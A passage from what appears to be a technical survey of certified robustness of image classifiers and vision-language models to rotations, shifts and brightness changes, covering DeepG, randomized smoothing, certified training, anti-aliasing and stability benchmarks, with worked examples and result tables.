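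2. Between the sampled angles, this line may lie above the true value, so calculate a limit on the overshoot. Within a short interval, the overshoot is at most its value at the centre plus half the interval's width times the steepest possible slope. Cutting the range into ever shorter intervals gives a limit of 0.10.
3. Lower the line by 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.90θ. It now lies below the pixel's value at every angle in the range.

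The second step works because the slope depends only on the rotation and the picture, so the interpolation formula gives a limit on the slope without requiring a measure of how fast the network's scores change.

A verifier then carries the lines through the network, layer by layer, and calculates the lowest possible lead of the correct label over each other label. If all these leads are positive, the picture has a certificate.

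Earlier work used a fixed interval for each pixel instead of lines, which ignores that all pixels share one angle. Suppose the correct label's lead is p − q, where p and q are two pixel values. As t goes from 0 to 1 during the rotation, p = 0.4 + 0.4t and q = 0.3 + 0.4t, so the lead is always 0.1. Intervals allow p to be 0.4 while q is 0.7, which gives a lead of −0.3, so the proof fails. With lines, the t terms cancel and the proof succeeds.

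On CIFAR-10, Balunović and colleagues tried to certify 100 test pictures against rotations of up to 10 degrees. The network classified 74 of them correctly. DeepG certified 65 of those, and intervals certified 21. Trying 100 random rotations fooled the network on 8 of the 9 that DeepG did not certify, leaving one undecided.

A network can be robust even without a certificate, because the lines also enclose pictures that no rotation can produce. For MNIST digits with combined changes in scale, angle, contrast and brightness, random attacks found no errors, but DeepG certified only 34 percent.

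### Splitting the range

As an image rotates, each pixel's value follows a curve, which a straight line approximates better over a smaller range of angles. Where the value changes smoothly, halving the range cuts the gap between curve and line to about a quarter. The verifier can therefore divide the range into pieces and prove robustness on each one separately. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, certified 86 percent of MNIST digits against rotations of up to 30 degrees either way with pieces of 6 degrees, and 98 percent with pieces of 1 degree. The network's clean accuracy on the same digits was also 98 percent, so every correctly classified digit had a certificate.

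The verifier must run separately on each piece. With several parameters, the total number of pieces is the product of the number for each parameter. For example, dividing horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 1 pixel either way into steps of 0.2 pixels gives 10 × 10 = 100 pieces.

*Certified geometric robustness* describes Super-DeepG, a faster version of DeepG. The best line in the first step always touches at least one sampled value, so the program can try all the candidates at once, for all pixels, on a graphics processor. Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture for rotations of up to 10 degrees took 1.9 seconds instead of about 2,390, and the share of pictures certified stayed at 65 percent. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

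*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) also tightens the limits, by using several lines on each side of the curve. With 6-degree pieces on MNIST, this certified 91 percent, compared with 86 percent for Super-DeepG, but it needs a solver that scales poorly to large networks.

### What limits the size of the network

Each layer makes the limits somewhat looser. If the input to a ReLU unit, which turns negative values into zero, could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the tightest straight-line upper limit on its output rises from 0 at an input of −1 to 1 at an input of 1. At an input of 0, that line allows an output of 0.5, although the true output is 0. In a deep network these errors build up until the final limits are too loose to prove anything.

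Computing time also grows with the size of the network. Balunović and colleagues certified rotations of only 2 degrees for two larger CIFAR-10 networks. The first had 312,000 units and a clean accuracy of 83.8 percent. DeepG certified 91.1 percent of the pictures this network classified correctly, at 528 seconds per picture. The second had 558,000 units and took 1,652 seconds per picture. Calculating the pixel lines took only about 25 of those seconds, so analysing the network took most of the time.

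Super-DeepG scaled to Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, by splitting the range of rotations, up to 5 degrees either way, into 500 pieces. It certified 18 percent of the images for a network that had no special training for rotations.

### Turning a vote into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the picture, as Engstrom and colleagues' voting defence does, but with the random changes chosen so that the vote shares imply a guarantee of robustness. It doesn't require analysing the network's internals.

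The basic version adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Let p_A be the probability that the network gives the winning label to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, start from the known result that the vote has the same winner for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

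$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then r = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

To see why, suppose there are only two labels. Changing the picture by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. The region where the network gives the winning label contains a share p_A of the original cloud. Of all regions with that share, the one whose share falls the most has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, and it keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). The label stays in the majority while this share is above one half, or equivalently while r is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With p_B = 1 − p_A, this is the formula above. The guarantee holds for any shape of the network's real decision boundary, because the argument assumes the worst one.

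Fischer and colleagues put the noise on the transformation's parameter instead of the pixels. The proof then needs only one property, that two transformations in a row add up to a single one:

$$T_\beta(T_\gamma(x)) = T_{\beta+\gamma}(x)$$

If rotations had this property, random angles with σ = 30 degrees and the same vote shares would guarantee that the answer doesn't change for rotations of up to 38 degrees.

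Brightness has this property, since adding 0.1 and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3. With σ = 0.4, a certificate for brightness changes of up to 0.4 requires the network to be right on about 84 percent of the random copies. Contrast works too if the picture is multiplied by e^k, because the exponents add. When the two are combined, doubling the contrast and then adding 0.1 is the same as adding 0.05 and then doubling the contrast, so Li and colleagues derive a separate condition that allows for this rescaling. They also certify whole-pixel shifts this way, filling the gap at the edge with a reflection of the picture. Shifts that fill the gap with black don't add up, because shifting back doesn't restore content that has left the frame, but there are few enough of them to check individually.

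Nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so the method estimates it from samples. Li and colleagues use up to 100,000 copies per picture and accept a 0.1 percent chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the guaranteed range is only about 3.8σ.

### Why rotations need a repair

Rotating a picture twice by 15 degrees doesn't give the same picture as rotating it once by 30 degrees, because each rotation interpolates between pixels. Shifts by a fraction of a pixel have the same problem. If a row of black pixels contains a single white one, with value 1, moving it by half a pixel turns it into two pixels of 0.5, and a second half-pixel move gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Moving it once by a whole pixel keeps its value at 1. The ℓ2 distance between the two results is 0.61.

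Fischer and colleagues repair the proof with a second layer of smoothing. They calculate a limit E on the ℓ2 distance between a picture rotated twice and the same picture rotated once by the total angle. An inner classifier votes over copies with added pixel noise, which guarantees that no change up to E, including the interpolation error, can alter its answer. An outer classifier then votes over random angles, and the proof can treat two rotations as one rotation by the sum of their angles. If the distance exceeds E with a small probability ρ, the guarantee remains valid after subtracting ρ from p_A and adding it to p_B.

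On CIFAR-10, the two votes together take 750,000 runs of the network per picture, with 15,000 noisy copies for each of 50 random angles. Blurring the pictures and blacking out their corners helped keep E small. For ImageNet, calculating E over all angles took too long, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error among random samples. Their ImageNet result of 16 percent at 30 degrees therefore holds only against an attacker who picks angles at random.

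Li and colleagues use pixel noise alone and turn the grid search into a proof. They rotate the picture to N angles αᵢ and calculate a guaranteed ℓ2 radius for each result. Let R be the smallest of these radii. The certificate holds if every rotation in the range is closer than R to one of the N pictures:

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \min_{i}\ \|x_\alpha - x_{\alpha_i}\|_2 \ <\ R$$

Here x with the subscript α is the picture rotated by α. To find an upper limit on the left-hand side, they place a second, much finer grid between the N angles and add a margin to cover the angles between its points, again based on how fast a rotation can change the pixels. The finer grid requires rotating the picture but not running the network. On CIFAR-10, with 556 angles and 200 finer points in each gap, this took less than two seconds per picture. The votes took longer, and full certification usually needed up to 200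 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10 and between 200 and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Li and colleagues built a separate smoothed classifier for each kind of change and tested it on 500 pictures. They also attacked it, and an ordinary network, with random and adaptive searches. The table gives the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks produced:

| Pictures | Change | Ordinary network under attack | Smoothed network under attack | Certified accuracy |
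|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 10° | 65.4% | 76.4% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 30° | 21.4% | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Shift up to 20 pixels | 4.2% | 86.0% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness up to 40% | 42.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness and contrast up to 40% | 9.6% | 85.8% | 82.4% |
| ImageNet | Rotation up to 30° | 37.0% | 37.8% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet | Shift up to 100 pixels | 46.2% | 69.2% | 50.0% |
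| ImageNet | Brightness up to 40% | 18.4% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | Brightness and contrast up to 40% | 0.0% | 68.4% | 61.4% |

For brightness, the proof leaves almost nothing undecided, and the ImageNet classifier's clean accuracy is 72.2 percent, close to the ordinary network's 74.4 percent. For rotation, clean accuracy on ImageNet falls much further, to 46.2 percent, because the network has to classify pictures with heavy pixel noise. Under attack, the smoothed classifier does barely better than the ordinary one. Halving the noise raises clean accuracy to 55.6 percent but lowers certified accuracy to 9.8 percent.

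Engstrom and colleagues' worst-of-10 training reached 52.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet under a grid search that combined rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts. The networks and the treatment of the corners differ, and the grid may have missed some shifts and rotations that cause errors. Still, the comparison suggests that worst-case training is the better choice for someone who wants the highest accuracy on rotated photographs and doesn't need a proof. The difference is smaller on CIFAR-10, where worst-of-10 training reached 69.2 percent under grid search and the certified accuracy for rotations alone was 63.6 percent.

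Smoothing can also cover several changes at once. Certified accuracy was 55.2 percent on CIFAR-10 and 26.6 percent on ImageNet for combined rotations of up to 30 degrees, brightness changes of up to 20 percent and additional pixel changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.05. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to more complex changes that don't combine by a simple rule.

### Training for certificates

A network can be robust and still be hard to certify. Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network in several ways and tried to certify shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction. The last two columns are shares of the correctly classified digits:

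| Training | Clean accuracy | Fooled by random shifts | Certified by DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Random shifts | 99.0% | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| ℓ∞ PGD | 98.9% | 45.5% | 20.2% |
| ℓ∞ PGD and random shifts | 99.1% | 1.0% | 77.0% |

Adding PGD to training with random shifts cut the error rate under attack by only 3 points but raised the share of images certified by about 30 points. The lines that bound each pixel's value leave some slack, which affects the network like small pixel noise, and PGD training makes the network less sensitive to such noise.

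Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, put the certificate into the training loss. For each batch of training pictures they draw a random angle θ, then calculate an interval for every pixel of each picture over the angles from θ − ν to θ + ν, where ν is small. Passing the intervals through the network gives the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for each other label. Write f̂ for this pessimistic list of scores. The loss is

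$$\kappa\, L\big(f(T_\theta(x)),\, y\big) + (1-\kappa)\, L\big(\hat f(T_{[\theta-\nu,\,\theta+\nu]}(x)),\, y\big)$$

Here κ, between 0 and 1, balances accuracy on the rotated picture against the guarantee. The second term is an upper limit on the loss within its small range of angles, whereas a search for the worst copy can underestimate the highest loss. Training on the second term lowers that upper limit.

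On MNIST with combined changes in scale, angle, contrast and brightness, the certified share rose from 34.0 to 92.6 percent. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees, certified accuracy was about the same as DeepG's (63.2 percent on the full test set), but clean accuracy was higher, at 80.5 percent compared with 71.2. The largest network tested on Tiny ImageNet had 32.2 percent clean accuracy and 17.4 percent certified accuracy for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

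Yang and colleagues also trained a network to predict a car's steering angle from a photograph of the road. When the photograph could tilt by up to 2 degrees, the guaranteed range for an ordinarily trained network's prediction spanned 180 degrees. Certified training narrowed that range to an average of 5.4 degrees and reduced the average error on unaltered photographs from 6.1 to 5.4 degrees.

The simple intervals work well only on networks trained for them. On a CIFAR-10 network without this training, Cohen and colleagues certified at most 23 percent of the pictures with intervals, however finely they split the range, and 65 percent with lines.

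### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Recent work extends the pixel limits from flat rotations to movements of the camera. When a camera turns, a road sign's shape in the picture changes as well as its position. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, derive a formula for each pixel's value as the camera moves, then enclose it with lines as DeepG does. The formula divides by the depth of the scene, so they also have to show that the limits still hold despite this division. The method suits flat objects such as signs, road markings and runways, and they used it to find systematic weaknesses in standard test networks. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) considers networks that steer a system from camera pictures in which several objects can each move differently.

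Methods that calculate limits layer by layer are hard to apply to transformers, the design behind most recent large vision models, because the sensitivity of their central operation, self-attention, is hard to limit tightly. Self-attention mixes information from all parts of a picture. *LipShiFT* (2025) replaces it with an operation that moves features between neighbouring positions and can't increase the distance between two inputs, which makes it possible to calculate how fast the whole network's scores can change. If no score changes by more than 1 per unit of distance and the correct label leads by 1, no pixel change with a norm below 0.5 can alter the answer. Despite the name, these certificates cover small pixel changes, not shifted pictures. Smoothing needs only a network's answers, so in principle it works with any transformer that stays accurate on the noisy copies.

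Yang, Montague and Liu (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, certify the robustness of models such as CLIP to changes in shape, size or style. They define each change with text prompts and its extent with a number, then calculate the range of extents over which the predicted label stays the same. This needs no extra pictures for each kind of change. The guarantee is meaningful only as far as the text-defined change matches what happens in real photographs.

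### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate for rotations of up to 30 degrees gives no guarantee at 31 degrees, or for a 10-degree rotation combined with fog. It also applies to only one interpolation rule and one way of filling the corners. Li and colleagues' brightness certificates assume that pixel values can go above 1, whereas a real camera cuts them off at 1 and loses detail in bright areas.

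Robustness can extend beyond the chosen set of transformations. When Li and colleagues widened the brightness range on ImageNet from 40 to 50 percent, certified accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Their classifiers for combined blur, shifts, brightness and contrast also did fairly well on the most severe common corruptions, though without a guarantee. They reached 67.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 65.6 for AugMix, and 21.9 percent on ImageNet-C, compared with 25.7 for AugMix.

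A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. If a classifier always calls a particular frog a bird, a proof that its answer never changes is still valid. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because the test pictures have known labels, but new pictures have no labels when the classifier is in use. Network designs that guarantee the same answer for every shift have the same limit.

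In use, the picture may also have been rotated before it arrives. A certificate around the altered picture is enough for pixel noise, because the original lies within the same radius, but not for rotations, because turning the picture back doesn't restore the original. Fischer and colleagues either use a limit on the interpolation error that holds for nearly all pictures of the same kind, or calculate every original that could have produced the picture. With the first approach, they could certify 91 of 100 MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 30 degrees, meaning that the answer was correct and the same as for the unseen original.

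## Do invariant architectures or very large datasets remove the need?

Specially designed networks can make a classifier almost immune to small shifts, sometimes with hardly any loss of accuracy. However, they cover only the transformations built into them, and their guarantees for shifts mostly apply only to cyclic shifts, which wrap the picture round at its edges. Training on very large datasets raises accuracy but hasn't removed the problem. In a 2024 test, moving the frame by one pixel could change a leading network's label for about one photograph in fifteen. Newer vision-language models still change some answers after slight shifts or changes in exposure.

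### Why convolution followed by pooling isn't invariant

Shifts don't change the total of a convolution's output over all positions, but they can change it after downsampling. Max pooling with a stride of 2, a common way to shrink a layer, divides a row of values into pairs and keeps the larger value from each pair:

| Input | Pairs | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | (0, 0) (1, 1) (0, 0) | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
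| Shifted by one: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | (0, 0) (0, 1) (1, 0) | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Shifted by two: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | (0, 0) (0, 0) (1, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

A shift of one doubles the total, while a shift of two leaves it unchanged because the pairs line up again. The strides of successive layers like this multiply. One network examined in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) has a combined stride of 60. Exact invariance holds only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is one shift in 3,600.

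Azulay and Weiss moved 1,000 ImageNet pictures by one pixel and counted how often the predicted label changed. For three of their six networks, it changed for 6 to 7 percent of pictures cropped in the usual way. When they shrank the pictures and placed them on a black background, the rate rose to 18 to 20 percent for those three networks and was 29 percent for another. These rates are for ordinary shifts, since they didn't search for the worst one.

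They also trained separate classifiers on the outputs of different layers. With early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5 percent of the time. The label changed more often with deeper layers, as expected if each round of shrinking does further damage.

Besides shrinking, layers that have a separate weight for every position can make a network sensitive to shifts. VGG-16, an older network, ends with such layers. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, replaced them with an average over all positions. This cut the average relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05 and the number of trainable parameters from 5.2 million to 82,000. The remaining sensitivity rose and fell at regular intervals, because shifts by a multiple of the pooling stride did less harm than those in between.

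### Blurring before shrinking

Zhang's 2019 remedy, anti-aliasing, splits pooling into three steps. The network takes the larger of each value and its neighbour at every position, blurs the result, and then keeps every second value.

In the example above, the first step turns (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). Blurring this by averaging each value with the next gives (0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0), and keeping every second value leaves (0.5, 1, 0), which totals 1.5. For the input shifted by one, the same steps leave (0, 1, 0.5), which also totals 1.5.

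Blurring a layer before discarding some of its values works because it removes detail too fine for the remaining grid. According to the sampling theorem, a basic result in signal processing, a network loses no information by discarding values if the layer contains no such detail. Otherwise, the fine detail reappears as a false coarse pattern, an effect known as aliasing, and this pattern changes when the picture moves.

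Zhang's method made networks much more stable on CIFAR-10 but helped less on ImageNet. When Azulay and Weiss tested networks with anti-aliasing on shrunken ImageNet pictures, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15 percent of the time. They blame the nonlinear steps that follow the blur. For example, if a row of seven values has a single 1 in fourth place and zeros elsewhere, blurring it with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives (0, 4, 4, 0). If the 1 is in third place, the result is (1, 6, 1, 0). Both add up to 8, but a unit that responds only to values above 5 responds to the second row and not the first.

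A network that never skips values avoids the problem entirely. Azulay and Weiss trained one on CIFAR-10, and it reached about 80 percent accuracy, similar to the same design with skipping. It was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for pictures shrunk to sizes it hadn't seen in training. Such a network would take too much computation for large pictures.

### Alias-free networks

Alias-free networks also guard against aliasing in the nonlinear steps. They move each layer's values to a finer grid, apply the nonlinear function there, filter out detail that the original grid can't represent, and return to that grid. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) extended this method from convolutional networks to vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and mix information between them. Moving the picture by one pixel changes the contents of every patch, so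 ordinary vision transformers aren't invariant to shifts either.

Their design replaces the usual mixing step, self-attention, with one that moves along with the picture. A simple version has the form

$$\text{output} = Q\, f(K^\top V)$$

Here Q, K and V are tables computed from the picture, with one row for each position and one column for each feature, and f can be any function. Each entry of KᵀV is found by multiplying a column of K by a column of V, position by position, and adding the results. For the columns (1, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0), the sum is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. After a cyclic shift by one position, the columns are (0, 1, 2) and (0, 3, 1), and the sum is still 5. KᵀV therefore stays the same when the picture shifts, but Q shifts with the picture, so the output shifts with it too.

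Michaeli and Soudry compared their network with an ordinary one and with adaptive sampling, in which the values themselves determine which positions to keep. In the pooling example, a rule such as "keep whichever alternate positions have the larger total" gives a total of 2 for both the original and the shifted row. The table shows ImageNet results for cyclic shifts. Each worst-case test tried 169 shifts, up to 6 pixels in whole-pixel steps or up to 3 pixels in half-pixel steps:

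| Network | Clean accuracy | Consistency, half-pixel shifts | Worst-case accuracy, whole-pixel shifts | Worst-case accuracy, half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

The alias-free network loses less than 1 point of accuracy in the worst case, and its design reduces clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. It also had the highest worst-case accuracy when shifts moved content out of the frame instead of wrapping it round. The main drawback is that training took 487 hours instead of 69, about seven times as long. Worst-of-10 training increases computation by a similar factor, but it also covers rotations.

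### Rotated filters and standard poses

Group-equivariant networks extend the idea behind convolution to rotations. They apply each filter in several orientations, such as 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Rotating the image by 90 degrees shifts each response to the next filter orientation, so the largest response over all orientations and positions stays the same. Steerable filters cover every angle because each is a weighted sum of a few basic patterns, and changing the weights rotates the filter. These designs need more memory and computation, and they restrict which filters the network can learn.

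A network built to handle quarter turns is not guaranteed to handle a 20-degree tilt, and the one Yang and colleagues tested did poorly when trained without random rotations.

Canonicalization leaves the classifier alone and rotates each picture to a standard pose first. It needs a function φ that estimates the picture's angle. Let R_θ be a rotation by θ and f the classifier. The method requires

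$$\varphi(R_\theta x) = \varphi(x) + \theta, \qquad \hat f(x) = f\big(R_{-\varphi(x)}\,x\big)$$

Suppose φ gives 5 degrees for a photograph of a moth and 25 degrees for the same photograph rotated by 20 degrees. The method turns each photograph back by its angle, so both end up in the same pose and get the same label. This pose doesn't have to be upright, as long as it is the same for every rotated copy. In practice, interpolation makes the two results slightly different unless the rotation is a quarter turn.

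One way to obtain φ is to train an equivariant network to score every candidate angle and choose the best. The usual training method assumes that the pictures already share one pose, which is rarely true. In *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment*, Schmidt and Stober (2025) correct the pictures during training by turning the 1 percent with the highest loss to their estimated standard pose every five passes through the data. For one collection of bird photographs, this altered only 1.2 percent of the pictures.

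On rotated photographs of birds and moths, this method beat equivariant networks and earlier canonicalization. It did no better than ordinary random augmentation on the birds, and did worse on the moths. The test favoured augmentation because it used the same rotations as the augmented training, but a developer who knows the range of rotations would also train on that range. These tests measured average accuracy at each angle, so they don't show which method has the highest worst-case accuracy.

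Both approaches work best when every orientation is equally valid, as with insects photographed from above. They are less suitable for digits such as 6 and 9, for which worst-case training can limit rotations to 30 degrees.

### What augmentation teaches

Nearly all image classifiers train on randomly placed crops, so they receive many shifted copies of each picture. They still don't become invariant to shifts. Azulay and Weiss argue that this is because a network only needs to be stable on pictures like those in its training data, and those pictures follow photographers' habits. In ImageNet, for example, nearly all photographs of Tibetan terriers are close-ups with the dog's face in the centre.

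To test this explanation, they measured how closely each test picture resembled its ten nearest training pictures. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical pictures, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30 percent of the time, even though all the pictures were cropped as in training. A CIFAR-10 experiment also supported this explanation, because augmentation improved stability mainly for the sizes and positions used in training.

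A much larger and more varied dataset makes fewer images atypical, so it should help. Some researchers expected that enough data would make special designs unnecessary.

### One-pixel shifts of real photographs

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested this expectation and the guarantees of shift-invariant designs using realistic shifts, like those that occur when a camera turns slightly. Suppose a scene has the values (9, 1, 2, 3, 4) and the frame shows the last four. A cyclic shift turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (4, 1, 2, 3), which still sums to 10, but turning the camera gives (9, 1, 2, 3), which sums to 15. A network that is perfectly invariant to cyclic shifts can therefore still change its output when new content enters at the edge.

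They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, resized them to 256 by 256 pixels, and moved a 224 by 224 pixel frame across each one. The main object always stayed inside the frame. They checked the predicted label, and also which of 1,300 other pictures of the same class had the most similar representation (the list of numbers that a network computes before choosing a label). A photograph counts as stable only if the result is the same for every shift up to the limit.

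| Network | Clean accuracy | Same label, 1 pixel | Same nearest picture, 1 pixel | Same label, 9 pixels | Same nearest picture, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 86.5% | 46.3% | 69.8% | 10.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 94.4% | 65.6% | 85.7% | 29.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 85.4% | 57.0% | 65.3% | 22.2% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 62.4% | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 97.3% | 89.8% | 87.7% | 55.0% |

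ConvNeXt-L was trained only on ImageNet, yet its labels were slightly more stable than those of DINOv2, which was trained at large scale, so more data alone evidently doesn't remove the sensitivity. OpenCLIP learned from two billion pairs of pictures and text, but its figures are harder to compare because Shifman and Weiss chose its labels by looking up similar pictures instead of training a classifier on its output.

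AFC, an alias-free convolutional network built for cyclic shifts, was the most stable of the five. Its guarantee did not extend to realistic shifts, and a realistic shift of one pixel could still change the nearest picture for about 10 percent of photographs.

Under the worst one-pixel shift, DINOv2's label stays the same for 93.5 percent of photographs, but the nearest picture stays the same for only 62.4 percent. For a classifier, the label is the relevant result. The label changes for the other 6.5 percent of photographs, and some of those labels were already wrong, so worst-case accuracy is at most about 6.5 points below clean accuracy.

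The nearest-picture test is also very strict, because a tiny change in the representation can swap two candidates at distances of 0.500 and 0.501. A changed result therefore doesn't mean that the representation moved far. It still matters in image search, where the user receives the nearest picture, and it may be an early sign of problems in other systems built on the same representation.

### Choosing the same crop every time

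Shifman and Weiss also offer a remedy that needs no training. Their method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, cuts a smaller square out of each picture before classifying it:

1. Give every possible crop a score that depends only on its pixels.
2. Discard crops at the edge of the range and those that score lower than one of their eight neighbours.
3. Classify the remaining crop with the highest score.

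The chosen crop needn't be centred on the object. If the original and shifted pictures lead to the same crop, the classifier receives identical pixels and must give the same answer. This works even when the crop is chosen using scores from a fixed filter of random numbers.

For a picture of n by n pixels, a crop of k by k and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the chance that every shifted version leads to the same crop is at least

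$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

With n = 224 and k = 140, the crop has 85 possible positions in each direction. Shifting the frame by up to one pixel in each direction brings the total to 87 by 87 crops, of which 83 by 83 are available in every frame. If the highest-scoring crop is equally likely to be anywhere, it is one of the shared crops with probability (83/87)², or 91 percent. This guarantee holds on average over many pictures, so it doesn't certify the result for any individual picture.

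The results were better than the guarantee because a good classifier often gives the same answer for two different crops. The table shows the version with the random filter:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Same nearest picture before | Same nearest picture after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 82.7% | 62.4% | 94.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 67.8% | 57.0% | 95.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 78.1% | 65.6% | 94.5% |
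| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 73.3% | 59.2% | 93.5% |

For DINOv2, the share of photographs with a stable label also rose, from 93.5 to 98.7 percent. Shifman and Weiss put the loss of accuracy at about 1 percent, but in the table it is about 1.5 points for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP and about 5 for the two ConvNeXt networks. The loss therefore depends heavily on how well a network handles small crops. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss if the method instead picks a normal 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel picture, though the formula then guarantees only 78 percent.

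The guarantee also weakens quickly for larger shifts. With the 140-pixel crop, it is only 8 percent at 24 pixels, the limit in Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet tests. For cyclic shifts by whole pixels, a version whose crops wrap round the edges is perfectly consistent at any distance, and DINOv2 keeps an accuracy of 83.9 percent. Neither version handles shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

### Vision-language models

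In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) gave vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, 27 mildly altered versions of each picture. The alterations included cyclic shifts of up to 16 pixels, added or removed borders, slight shrinking, rotations of 30 degrees and short texts printed on the picture.

At least one of the eight shifts changed GPT-4o's answer for 19 percent of 560 pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer for 17 percent. The two rotations did so for 15 and 16 percent. Printed text changed at least one of GPT-4o's answers for 92 percent of pictures, but some of those texts were instructions on what to answer.

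Shifting, rotating and slightly shrinking the picture each changed about 8 percent of GPT-4o's answers. Some of those changes may have nothing to do with the edits, because hosted models can give different answers to the same input. Asking about the unaltered picture several times would show how much of the 8 percent comes from this variation.

Both models are out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Answer, Different Representations* that at least one small shift changed Qwen3-VL-2B's answer for 16.8 percent of pictures. They calculated the probability of each multiple-choice answer directly, so random variation in generated text can't explain their results.

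These changes barely affect average accuracy, so a benchmark that reports only that figure would hide nearly all of this instability. Among 27,944 shifted copies, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right, a net loss of less than 0.3 percentage points.

Larger models were more accurate but no more stable. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters:

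| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | Pictures with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 67.1% |

The last column includes text printed on the picture, which may mislead larger models more because they read it better. The stability of the smallest LLaVA model means little because its accuracy is 33 percent. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) also reports that robustness doesn't depend on the number of parameters. On one of its tests, mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by 8 points, more than some other types of change did even when severe.

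The most recent test, in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), covers exposure instead of movement. It made pictures slightly lighter or darker and asked multi-step physics reasoning questions. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 9.6 percent of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 on 21.7 percent and Qwen3-VL-8B on 47.6 percent. The two hosted models were right more than 90 percent of the time on the original pictures. Here too, some of their changed answers may be random variation.

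Jung and colleagues suggest that a small difference early in the reasoning can grow as the model generates text. In one example, the model produced identical text for two versions of a picture until one word differed, and the final answers disagreed. Their method adjusts the model's internal values whenever its prediction of the next word is uncertain. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this restored 64.5 percent of the answers that a change in exposure had altered, but it also changed about 12 percent of the answers that had been stable.

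### Rotated pictures and the language part

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, April 2026) tested six vision-language models on rotation. All six correctly named the object in every photograph turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The test was easy because there were only seven possible answers and the models saw the upright photograph beside the rotated one.

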